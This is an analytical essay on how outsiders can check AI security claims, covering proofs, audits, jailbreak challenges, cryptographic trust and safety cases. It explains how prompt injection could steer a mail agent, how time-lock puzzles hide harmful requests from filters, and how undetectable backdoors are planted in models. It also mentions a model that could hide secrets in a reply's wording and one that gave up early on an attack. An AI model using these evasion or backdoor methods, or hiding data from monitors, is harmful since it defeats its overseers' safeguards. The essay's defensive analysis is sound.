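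The proofs are written in Lean, a proof checker, and describe the same program that calls the model. Murray's image certifier lacked that link between the theorem and the software that runs. On the banking tasks, an agent written in the language completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. If the theorem is correct, those two must have used something it doesn't cover, such as a policy that permitted the harmful action.

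### What the mail agent's developer could promise

The table shows how far the mail server would protect the company if it checked every recipient against the approved list, assuming the developer has proved the check correct.

| What the attacker achieves | Does the address check stop it? |
|---|---|
| The agent tries to send the price list to an outside address | Yes |
| The agent tries to add the attacker to the approved list | Only if the agent has no means of editing the list |
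| The agent copies the price list into the text of a reply | No, because the check covers only attached files |
| The agent sends a file to a customer whose account the attacker has taken over | No |
| The agent sends a colleague false information | No |

The last row is probably the most serious. An attacker emails the agent that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent passes this on to the accounts department. The department's address is on the list, no file has left the company, and the proof is still valid, but the next payment goes to the attacker. CaMeL would have the same problem if its policy allowed the message, because its tags record where information came from, not whether it is true. The tags could at least show the accountant that the new account number came from an outside email.

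A superhuman attacker who can't get past the address check will focus on the rows marked "no". The developer can therefore promise only that no incoming message can make the agent send a file to an unlisted address.

### What program verification now achieves

Until recently, proving even a small program correct took an enormous amount of work. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, the operating-system core whose proof did not cover the Spectre flaw. A proof checker has confirmed that seL4's code, about 8,700 lines, does exactly what its specification says for every input. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code.

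In October 2026, Anthropic and a partner company, Theorem, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) explains that the proofs are about the compiled code, the form that a computer runs. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes, and proved that these tests could never fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 such tests and every input under 64 megabytes, far more than anyone could try.

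*Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, puts the proofs at about 180 million lines, 900 times as many as for seL4. During the work, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

Most of these proofs establish much less than seL4's does. They show that a test program won't crash, misuse memory or fail its own internal checks when it runs on a modelled processor and operating system. A mail server that sent every file to the attacker would satisfy them, as long as it did none of these things. Some of the project's results go further. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows its published standard. The project also produced a verified interpreter for part of the Python language, and CaMeL relies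 on a component of this kind.

The mail agent's developer could now reasonably aim to prove that the server obeys the address rule. Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that he would prefer AI-written code with a proof of correctness to handwritten code.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, warn that an AI may prove the wrong statement. In one of their examples, an AI had to translate into formal language the false claim that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 51$ (the right answer is 45). The AI declared $x$ to be a whole number, but no whole number satisfies $3^x = 5$. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof about the mail server could fail in the same way if it covered only "valid" messages and no message met the definition of valid.

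An AI can also write a proof about the wrong program. When researchers asked Claude for a formal model of part of Etcd, a widely used data store, it essentially reproduced a model from the appendix of a well-known paper. The model passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Proofs about compiled code largely avoid this problem because nobody has to write a separate description of the program.

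### WPA2, secure in parts

An attack on Wi-Fi in 2017 showed how security can fail even when the proofs are sound and people have read them. Under WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks, a device and the network first exchange four messages, called the handshake, to agree on a secret key. They then use the key to encrypt data. In 2005, researchers proved that the handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker alters or replays messages. Others had proved the encryption secure, provided the device never uses the same key with the same packet number twice.

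That condition matters because WPA2 encrypts a message $m$ by combining it with a stream of key bits $k$. The encrypted message is $c = m \oplus k$, where $\oplus$ flips each bit of $m$ that lines up with a 1 in $k$. The key and the packet number determine $k$. If two messages use the same $k$, then

$$c_1 \oplus c_2 = m_1 \oplus m_2$$

The key has dropped out, and an attacker who knows one message can read the other.

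Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains how Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens made devices break the condition. When a device receives the third message of the handshake, it installs the key and starts counting its packets from zero. If an attacker blocks the device's acknowledgement, the network sends the third message again, and the device reinstalls the same key and restarts the count. The key was still secret, as the first proof guaranteed, but apparently nobody had looked closely at whether the handshake preserved the condition the second proof depended on.

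Galois' *Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability* points out that the attack didn't invalidate either proof, since neither covered this behaviour. Galois, which does verification work itself, blames researchers who announce that they have "proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something narrower. Researchers later modelled the key exchange and the encryption together, reproduced the attack in that model, and proved that certain countermeasures prevent it.

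The mail agent could have the same kind of gap if one program checks the address and another delivers the message. If the two interpret an unusual address differently, the first can approve one recipient while the second sends the file to another, even though each follows its own specification. The proof should therefore cover the whole route from the model's request to delivery. It will still rest on assumptions, such as that no approved mailbox forwards its mail to outsiders. Listing them shows both sceptics and attackers where to look for weaknesses.

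### A limit on filters

The address check works because a program can easily tell whether an address is on a list. Recognising harmful text is harder. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no fast filter can do it.

Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that is quick to set but slow to solve. The setter multiplies two primes to get $n$, and the solver has to square a number $t$ times, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$ each time. With $n = 77$ and $t = 10$, a solver who starts from 2 reaches the answer, 16, after ten squarings. The setter can take a shortcut because he knows that $77 = 7 \times 11$. He subtracts 1 from each prime and multiplies the results to get 60, finds that $2^{10}$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and calculates $2^4 = 16$. With much larger primes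 and a billion squarings, the setter still finishes quickly, while everyone else has to do the whole calculation.

An attacker can use such a puzzle to lock a harmful request, then hide both in an innocent-looking prompt. The attacker has a language model write the prompt, but uses the hidden data to make the word choices that would normally be random. Because the data looks random, the prompt looks like any other. The model that Ball and colleagues constructed recovers the data from the word choices, solves the puzzle and carries out the request. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this prompt from a harmless one.

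The theorem shows that no fast filter can be guaranteed to work for every model, assuming nobody can find a shortcut without knowing the primes. It concerns a model built to decode such prompts, which Ball and colleagues admit may be contrived, so a filter in front of an ordinary chatbot might still work. But an outsider who can't inspect the weights can't easily rule out that a model has this hidden ability. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with far more computing time than the model fails.

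Ball and colleagues proved a similar result for filters that inspect a model's answers. The result applies when harm is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients.

These results weaken any guarantee based on a small model that screens prompts for a larger one, as many guardrails do. The theorem about prompts doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, but then somebody has to show that the filter itself can be trusted. Ball and colleagues go further and conclude that filters outside the model can't achieve safety, which is too broad if it includes checks on actions. The mail server doesn't have to judge whether a message is harmful, and no hidden puzzle can add an address to its list. CaMeL's fixed plan is also unaffected, since it never tries to detect hostile text.

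The theorems do matter for the text of the agent's replies. A sufficiently capable model under an attacker's control could use much the same method to hide the price list in the wording of a polite answer, and a filter might find nothing wrong. The developer can prevent this by controlling what the model reads, because a model that has never had access to the price list, directly or through another program, can't reveal it. The agent then can't quote a price from the list to an unapproved customer who asks for one.

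## What must outsiders be able to check for themselves?

A proof about the mail server, or an attack test that finds no weakness, should convince outsiders only if they can check it or trust someone who has. Cryptographers have more experience with this problem than AI developers. Banks and governments rely on ciphers that nobody has proved secure, without taking the designers' word that they are safe.

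### How ciphers earn trust

Cipher designers follow Kerckhoffs' principle and keep only the key secret, so they can publish the whole design and invite outsiders to try to break it. If security depended on hiding the design, one leak could ruin the cipher for everyone, and only the designers' colleagues could search it for flaws.

In 1997, NIST invited anyone to submit a design for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher of its kind. Cryptographers, including rival entrants, spent about two years attacking the fifteen candidates in public. NIST picked the entry by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, and made it the standard in 2001.

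People have kept attacking AES ever since. The version with the shortest key scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers can break a weakened version with seven rounds much faster than by trying every key. The remaining three rounds are a rough safety margin, and outsiders can watch whether it shrinks.

None of this is proof. Pimpale (2026) warns in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately, depends on shaky mathematical assumptions. RSA, one such system, would fail if someone found a fast way to factor large numbers into primes, and nobody has proved that this is impossible.

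### What surviving human attack is now worth

Years of scrutiny can miss a fatal flaw. SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, was a candidate in a NIST contest for cryptography that quantum computers can't break. The idea behind it dated from 2011, but in 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in about an hour on an ordinary computer. Their attack used a theorem published in 1997, whose relevance other experts had missed.

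RSA has weakened more gradually. Researchers measure progress by factoring published challenge numbers, and the record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to PostQuantum.com, people working with AI coding agents raised it to 862 bits in early September 2026 and to 896 bits 16 days later. The agents adapted existing software to run on graphics chips, which made a known attack easier to carry out but revealed no new flaw in RSA. Anyone can check both results by multiplying the factors.

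AI has also found new mathematical weaknesses. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method that had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours for about $100,000, supervised by a researcher who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key by a factor of about 67 million, from $2^{64}$ steps to $2^{38}$. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but HAWK's keys would have to double in size to give the strength its designers intended.

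The same model made the best attack on seven-round AES 200 to 800 times faster. That attack remains impractical, because the defender would have to encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choice, and it doesn't work on all ten rounds. In early runs Claude gave up, writing that there was "nothing easy to find", and it made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. Anyone who counted those early runs as failed attacks would have overstated the evidence for AES's security, because Claude had hardly tried.

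In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they had been there all along. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's new post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods.

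A clean record against human experts is weaker evidence of security once AI can find weaknesses that experts miss. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 out of 100 new ciphers have a weakness that a strong AI could find, and that human experts find ten of those weaknesses in two years. Of the 90 ciphers left, 40 are weak, so the chance that any one of them is weak has fallen only from 50% to 44%. If an AI then attacks those 90 and finds nine in ten of the remaining weaknesses, four weak ciphers are left among 54, and the chance falls to 7%.

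AES has had far more scrutiny than HAWK, so its record is still substantial evidence of its security. For newer designs, outsiders should ask which AI systems have attacked them and how much effort went into the attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that AI will give people real confidence in the mathematical problems that survive its attacks, if any do.

### Where the comparison with ciphers breaks down

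Unlike a cipher, a language model has no short, replaceable key that protects it once everything else is public. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5, anyone could retrain the model to stop refusing, so full public inspection would destroy the protection being checked. The mail server's address check is more like a cipher, because its developer can publish the code and an attacker who reads it still can't send a file to an unlisted address.

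AI systems also change too quickly to build a long record. AES has stayed the same since 2001, while developers replace their leading models within months. HAWK's two-year review would outlast many commercial models.

Cryptographers can also agree on what counts as a break more easily than people judging jailbreaks, who may see an attack work and still disagree about whether the answer was dangerous. As Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), anyone can check a full attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers keys. Smaller speed-ups are harder to check, and two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result.

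However, developers could copy the practice of attacking weakened versions. Testers could attack the mail agent with its filters switched off, then with some of them on, and report how many layers they got through. If they beat every layer but one, the agent passed with almost no margin.

### What each kind of access can establish

Developers won't publish everything, so outsiders depend on auditors, and what auditors can learn depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the usual categories of black-box and white-box access. Outside-the-box access covers training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results.

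| Access | What an auditor can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box: inputs and outputs | That a particular attack works | Whether other attacks would work, and which part of the system stopped the failures |
| White-box: weights and internal activity, with the ability to retrain | Whether stronger attacks work, and whether a dangerous ability remains beneath the refusals | What went into the training, and what surrounds the model in use |
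| Outside-the-box: training data, code and records | Whether the data contains known kinds of poison, and whether the developer acted on problems it found | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can test it too |

An auditor with black-box access is also easy to mislead. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test questions can change the answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

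With white-box access, an auditor can run tests that no user could. The auditor can alter the model's internal activity directly instead of searching for text that would have the same effect. This gives the auditor more freedom than a real attacker has, so a model that still behaves well has passed a harder test. The auditor can also retrain the model on a few harmful examples. If a dangerous ability quickly returns, the safety training had suppressed it without removing it.

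A model's internal activity can sometimes provide evidence that a behaviour is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. An auditor who sees only the model's answers can collect examples in which it doesn't, while one who sees its internal activity can test whether that activity contains any trace of the user's politics. If a classifier can't find one, the model probably can't tailor its answers that way. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the classifier may have missed the trace, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

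Training data can reveal problems that are hard to find by testing the finished model. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found hateful and abusive material that others had overlooked. An auditor who also has the weights from before and after a repair can check what the repair changed.

Auditors still need to test the product from outside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides evidence about the actual system. An auditor who studies only the weights might miss the filters and instructions that customers encounter.

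Most auditors don't get much more than this minimum. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that access to model internals, source code and training data is highly limited, and that even black-box access depends on the developer's discretion. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access and suggests the deepest for models whose abilities have jumped or whose release decision depends on the audit. The deepest level seems the right starting point for checking a claim that a system can resist superhuman attackers.

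### Public challenges

A developer can also let the public attack its system. Anthropic did this with its Constitutional Classifiers, filters it trained on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. It first invited people to attack a prototype. By its account, 183 of them spent more than 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype also refused too many harmless requests.

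In February 2025 Anthropic opened a revised version to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons that the model was supposed to refuse. It reported that 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge. Within about a week, four of them got answers to all eight questions, one using a universal jailbreak.

Someone who knew only about the first 3,000 hours might have concluded that no human could find a universal jailbreak. The two results show that total hours of testing are a poor measure of how hard a system is to break, although they aren't strictly comparable, because the revised version refused far fewer harmless requests and may have been easier to break. The public participants spent an average of 11 hours each, and a determined attacker could spend much longer.

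In a larger competition to test prompt injection, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, analysed the results with the UK AI Security Institute, the security firm Gray Swan and several AI companies, and describes them in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

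That is enough to refute a claim that any of the 13 models resists all prompt injections. The models could still differ greatly in how often attacks succeed, since each faced about 19,000 attempts on average. CAISI found that some models were compromised far more often than others, and that more capable models were not always more secure.

CAISI also found that attacks on the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. When a developer reports that its model resisted a collection of known attacks, outsiders can therefore judge the result by where the attacks came from. The result means little if they came from contests against weak models. Attacks that had already beaten the most robust models available provide better evidence, but testing with new attacks is still necessary.

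Entrants in a prize challenge usually want to win, so they have less reason than a developer's own testers to stop early. The organiser still decides what counts as a win and how much to pay. Someone who could sell a universal jailbreak for more than the prize may prefer not to enter, so a challenge that nobody wins is only weak evidence that attackers can't succeed.

### Backdoors that an auditor can't find

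An auditor with the full weights may still be unable to detect sabotage by the developer. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires a company to train a loan-approval model. The company secretly wants to sell approvals, so it needs a way to make the model accept any application by changing a few unimportant digits.

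Their first method uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. In outline, the company takes an honest model $h$ and turns it into

$$\tilde{h}(x) = \begin{cases} \text{approve} & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\ h(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A doctored application carries a signature in its unimportant digits. If the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions, it would have to forge a signature to find any application on which the backdoored classifier $\tilde{h}$ and the original $h$ differ. Even seeing other customers' doctored applications wouldn't let it make a new one. This kind of backdoor can be added to any classifier, but a bank that could inspect the model's workings might notice the signature check.

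Goldwasser and colleagues therefore designed another backdoor that survives inspection. Training starts from random numbers, and the company chooses numbers with a hidden pattern that only its key reveals. It then runs the agreed training program on the agreed data. The researchers proved that no efficient program, even one given the weights, the data and the random numbers, can distinguish the resulting network from an honest one unless it can solve a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

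The proof covers two simple kinds of network, not today's large language models. It shows that such a backdoor is possible but gives no evidence that any particular developer has planted one. It also depends on the same sort of unproved assumption as encryption, so an AI that solved the underlying mathematical problem could expose the backdoor.

A certificate of robustness holds even if the network has a backdoor, so no hidden trigger can work within the certified distance. But a sound certifier can never certify a network in which every input has a trigger. If an efficient certifier could certify honest networks from the same training method, running it would distinguish them from the backdoored ones. So if the backdoor is undetectable, no efficient certifier can certify the honest networks either.

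An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's training data has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who teach a model to recognise a trigger only through the labels on those examples. A defender with the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can run the same training, so the defender can learn any trigger rule that the model can. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found no backdoor that worked for the attacker but stayed hidden from the defender.

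However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, and a careful attacker will make these rare. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover a developer who controls the random numbers or writes the weights directly. Training data and weights are therefore useful evidence that strangers haven't poisoned the model, but they aren't enough to rule out tampering by the developer.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest remedies that don't require anyone to find the backdoor. The developer could supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed training program correctly, using random numbers provided by the customer or generated jointly by several independent parties. Producing the proof takes much more computing than the training alone, and it helps only if the customer knows what program to ask for. Adding noise to each input may disrupt a trigger, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the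 trigger is. The signature backdoor can survive a little extra training.

The address check is a simpler safeguard for the mail agent. A secret phrase could make the model try to send the price list to a stranger, but the mail server would still block the message.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, the American government suspended access to an AI model because of a jailbreak that hardly anyone outside the dispute could examine. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, describing it as a powerful model "made safe for general use". It also released a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, to selected partners for defensive security work.

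On the evening of 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. Anthropic understood the possible jailbreak to be asking the model to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, that other public models could find them, and that thousands of hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

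Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gave a fuller account on 30 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic had not mentioned this code in its first statement. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

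Several claims were in dispute, and the evidence for them varied.

| Claim | Evidence that Anthropic described |
|---|---|
| The technique got past the safeguards | Amazon's report. Anthropic accepted this and trained a new filter to block the technique |
| The technique gave attackers nothing new | Anthropic's own tests, in which weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested, at least eight, could write the same exploit |
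| The repair works | Anthropic's figure that the new filter blocks the technique in over 99% of cases |
| The safeguards are strong in general | Tests by CAISI, which, according to Anthropic, agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong" |

The comparison with weaker models is the most persuasive of these because anyone with Amazon's prompts and the code could easily repeat it on the same models. But Anthropic's two posts include neither, so readers have to rely on its description. The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported, not adaptations of it, and Anthropic admits that the filter also blocks more requests that are harmless.

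The public record doesn't show which evidence persuaded the government. The Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". It also cites press reports of a letter from Lutnick recording Anthropic's agreement to look for security risks and report malicious activity. The government may have accepted that the jailbreak was minor, or it may have lifted the order because Anthropic had blocked the technique and made these promises.

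Part of the trouble was that nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a failure. A narrow jailbreak disproves the claim that the safeguards always work, but Anthropic had said at the launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible. A narrow jailbreak is consistent with the claim that universal jailbreaks are very hard to find. "Safe for general use" could mean either claim or something else.

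Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four points: how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use, and how easy they are to obtain. An agreed scale would help, but this one measures the danger of a jailbreak more than the strength of the safeguards. When a competitor releases a more capable model, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what attackers can already do and so scores lower, even though the safeguards have not improved. Outsiders would also need someone other than the developer to do the scoring.

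### Keeping attacks secret while letting others check

Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to restrict access to their cryptographic findings, since an attacker could use them before people had replaced the affected systems. OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself for a similar reason. But hiding an attack doesn't stop others from finding it. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that testing cryptography makes it stronger, and both companies cite Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries.

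A trusted intermediary can help. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the discovery new and valid but declined to name the algorithms. That gives outsiders more than the companies' word, but the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so the two governments' assurances aren't independent.

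Another option is to delay publication. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June 2026 and published it, with working code, in late July. This was easy because nobody was using HAWK yet. For a jailbreak, the developer could fix the system before releasing the prompts. Outsiders could then try them on the old version if the developer kept it available for testing.

Someone who has found an attack can sometimes prove it without revealing the method. If the attack breaks a cipher, a sceptic can create a new key and challenge the finder to recover it. If it is a jailbreak, the sceptic can choose forbidden questions at random, and the finder can return the model's answers with confirmation from the developer's logs that the model produced them. A few successes would be convincing, but no similar demonstration can prove that a system resists attack.

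Auditors can also test a model without its weights leaving the developer's computers. Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which auditors write and debug their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For deeper work, auditors could visit the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors visit nuclear sites. Confidentiality agreements could protect trade secrets, as they do in financial audits.

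These arrangements make it possible to repeat the tests, but the public still has to rely on the auditors. To reduce this reliance, an auditor could publish a hash of the full test plan before starting. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can produce a different file with the same hash. When the auditor releases the plan, anyone can check that it hasn't changed. This would expose an auditor who dropped the tests that the model failed.

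### Is the tested model the one people use?

An honest audit is of little use if customers get a different system. Fable 5 changed within weeks, when Anthropic added a filter before restoring access. Anthropic also sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells users when it does. A tester who overlooked those notices could credit Fable 5 with answers that came from Opus.

Users may not know about other differences. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that AI researchers and developers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Auditors who don't know about such limits can't tell whether a model failed at a task because it lacked the ability or because a hidden limit stopped it.

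A developer could start by publishing a hash of the system that the auditors tested:

$$c = H(\text{weights}, \text{filters}, \text{instructions}, \text{settings})$$

Here $H$ is the program that calculates the hash $c$. The hash has to cover the whole system, because the developer could switch off a filter without changing the weights. The hash only identifies a set of files, so someone still has to show that the public servers are running them.

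Some chips can sign a fingerprint of the software they have loaded, which a customer's computer could compare with the one in the audit report before sending a request. The customer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the developer, and a superhuman attacker might find a flaw in the chip. Cryptographic methods could also prove that a particular answer came from a particular model without revealing its weights, but they still require a great deal of computation for large models.

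Auditors can make cheaper spot checks through ordinary customer accounts, comparing the answers with those of the copy they tested. If a developer gives a different model to 5% of customers, the chance that none of 60 randomly chosen accounts receives it is $0.95^{60}$, or about 5%. This calculation fails if the developer can recognise the auditors' accounts, or if the hidden difference appears only in response to requests the auditors don't make.

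Even a perfect match is evidence only about the version that was checked. Each time the developer changes a filter or retrains the model, it would have to publish a new fingerprint and state which of the old tests have been repeated.

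## How can the evidence be joined into an argument a sceptic could accept?

Outsiders may have a proof about the mail server, a table of failed attacks and an auditor's report, and still not know whether these together establish the developer's claim. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, engineers connect their evidence in a safety case, a structured written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A British defence standard quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) requires the argument to be "compelling, comprehensible, and valid" for a particular application in a particular environment.

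### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case splits a top claim into smaller claims that together imply it, until evidence can support each one directly. The mail agent's developer might split "no message can get a protected file to an outsider" into "the mail server blocks every address that isn't on the list" and "files can leave only through the mail server". A proof could support the first claim and an inspection of the network could support the second. If files can also leave through a shared calendar, the second claim is false, so the top claim no longer follows even though the first is still true.

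A defeater is a specific reason why a step might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the support for it. A log showing that a stranger received the price list would rebut the developer's claim. Discovering that testers never sent a message with an attachment would only undercut it. Most signs of a weak attack test are undercutting defeaters, since they leave open whether the system is secure.

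*Assurance 2.0* (2020) proposes that developers search for defeaters systematically and record the search in the case. According to *Defeater Cards* (2026), they should also record why they dismissed a defeater and what they assumed. Suppose a developer dismisses the threat of an attacker sending a million messages because the email provider limits each sender to 100 a day. If the provider lifts the limit, a reviewer can see from the record which defeater to reopen.

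### From the effort of an attack to an estimate of risk

An attack test may show that a skilled person needs 60 days to find a jailbreak, but not whether 60 days is long enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could answer that question. In its example, an imaginary developer has an AI assistant that could help someone cause large-scale harm, and claims that the assistant's safeguards keep the expected harm below a threshold.

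The developer gives a red team a set of harmful requests and records how many each tester gets the system to answer over time. A separate team measures how long it takes a banned user to get a new account. When a tester would be banned, the developer instead adds that time to the tester's total and lets them keep working. Apart from routine repairs, the developer doesn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, because the safeguards might then stop only those testers.

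The next step is to estimate how many attackers would put in that much effort. The expected harm per year is

$$R = aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f(t)\,dt$$

Here $a$ is the number of attempts per year and $D$ the damage from a successful one. The function $f(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Suppose that an attacker can make $Q$ requests a day without safeguards, and that getting $r$ requests past the safeguards takes an extra $E(r)$ days. Then

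$$p_{\text{with safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{without safeguards}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

In other words, the attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 people a year make an attempt, and that those who finish the necessary work succeed 10% of the time. Without safeguards, the work takes 30 days and half the people persist that long, so one succeeds per year on average. Safeguards add 60 days, and only one person in 20 persists for all 90 days, which cuts the average to 0.1 successes a year. If the assistant didn't exist, the work would take 180 days, one person in 100 would finish it, and the average would be 0.02. The assistant therefore adds 0.08 successes a year with safeguards and 0.98 without them.

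The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to write the example, explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* that this method is attractive because a developer that knows how much risk is tolerable can set a threshold for the safeguards. If 0.08 extra successes a year is the most that anyone will accept, the safeguards in the example have to take up at least 60 days of attackers' time.

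Clymer and colleagues offer expert judgement as their evidence at seven points in the argument, and they describe the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, so the result is only as reliable as those estimates. The calculation covers only novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It depends on the testers being more competent, on average, than the attackers. That is plausible for novices working alone, but not for novices who can use a superhuman AI attacker. If such an AI could get past the safeguards in an afternoon, $E(r)$ would fall almost to zero and the risk would return to nearly one success a year, whatever the human testers had measured.

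The example follows a five-step procedure from AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers it is considering, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. AISI wants third parties to gather some of the evidence or assess it, and recommends showing them the final justification. But the steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective.

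### What OpenAI adopted in 2026

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain training runs of their most advanced models. The company described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could soon be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability makes an AI system more complex in unexpected ways.

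Two months later OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which explains how it controls a model from training to release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a model starts in isolated research, then moves to use by staff, and finally to public release. Before each move, OpenAI reviews both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence doesn't meet the company's standard, it may stop training or hold the model back.

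OpenAI relies on four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, the company depends mainly on isolation and monitoring because it doesn't yet trust training alone to prevent harm. After release, when the model has to be useful to millions of people, it relies more on training, filters and investigating misuse afterwards.

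Stating which protection matters at which stage makes OpenAI's reasoning easier to challenge. Outside testers also examine its most capable models before release. But an internal advisory group may check the company's decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. A sceptic would therefore still want someone with no tie to the company to judge whether the evidence is enough.

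### A case for the mail agent

The mail agent's developer can aim for a more rigorous case because it can limit what the agent is able to do. Suppose it redesigns the agent so that every incoming message starts a new session with no memory of the others. A session that has opened the company's drive can send messages only to approved addresses. A session that hasn't opened it can write to anyone but has no secrets to reveal. The developer then makes this claim:

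*Until 30 June, no incoming message can make version 12 of the agent send any part of a protected file to an address outside the approved list.*

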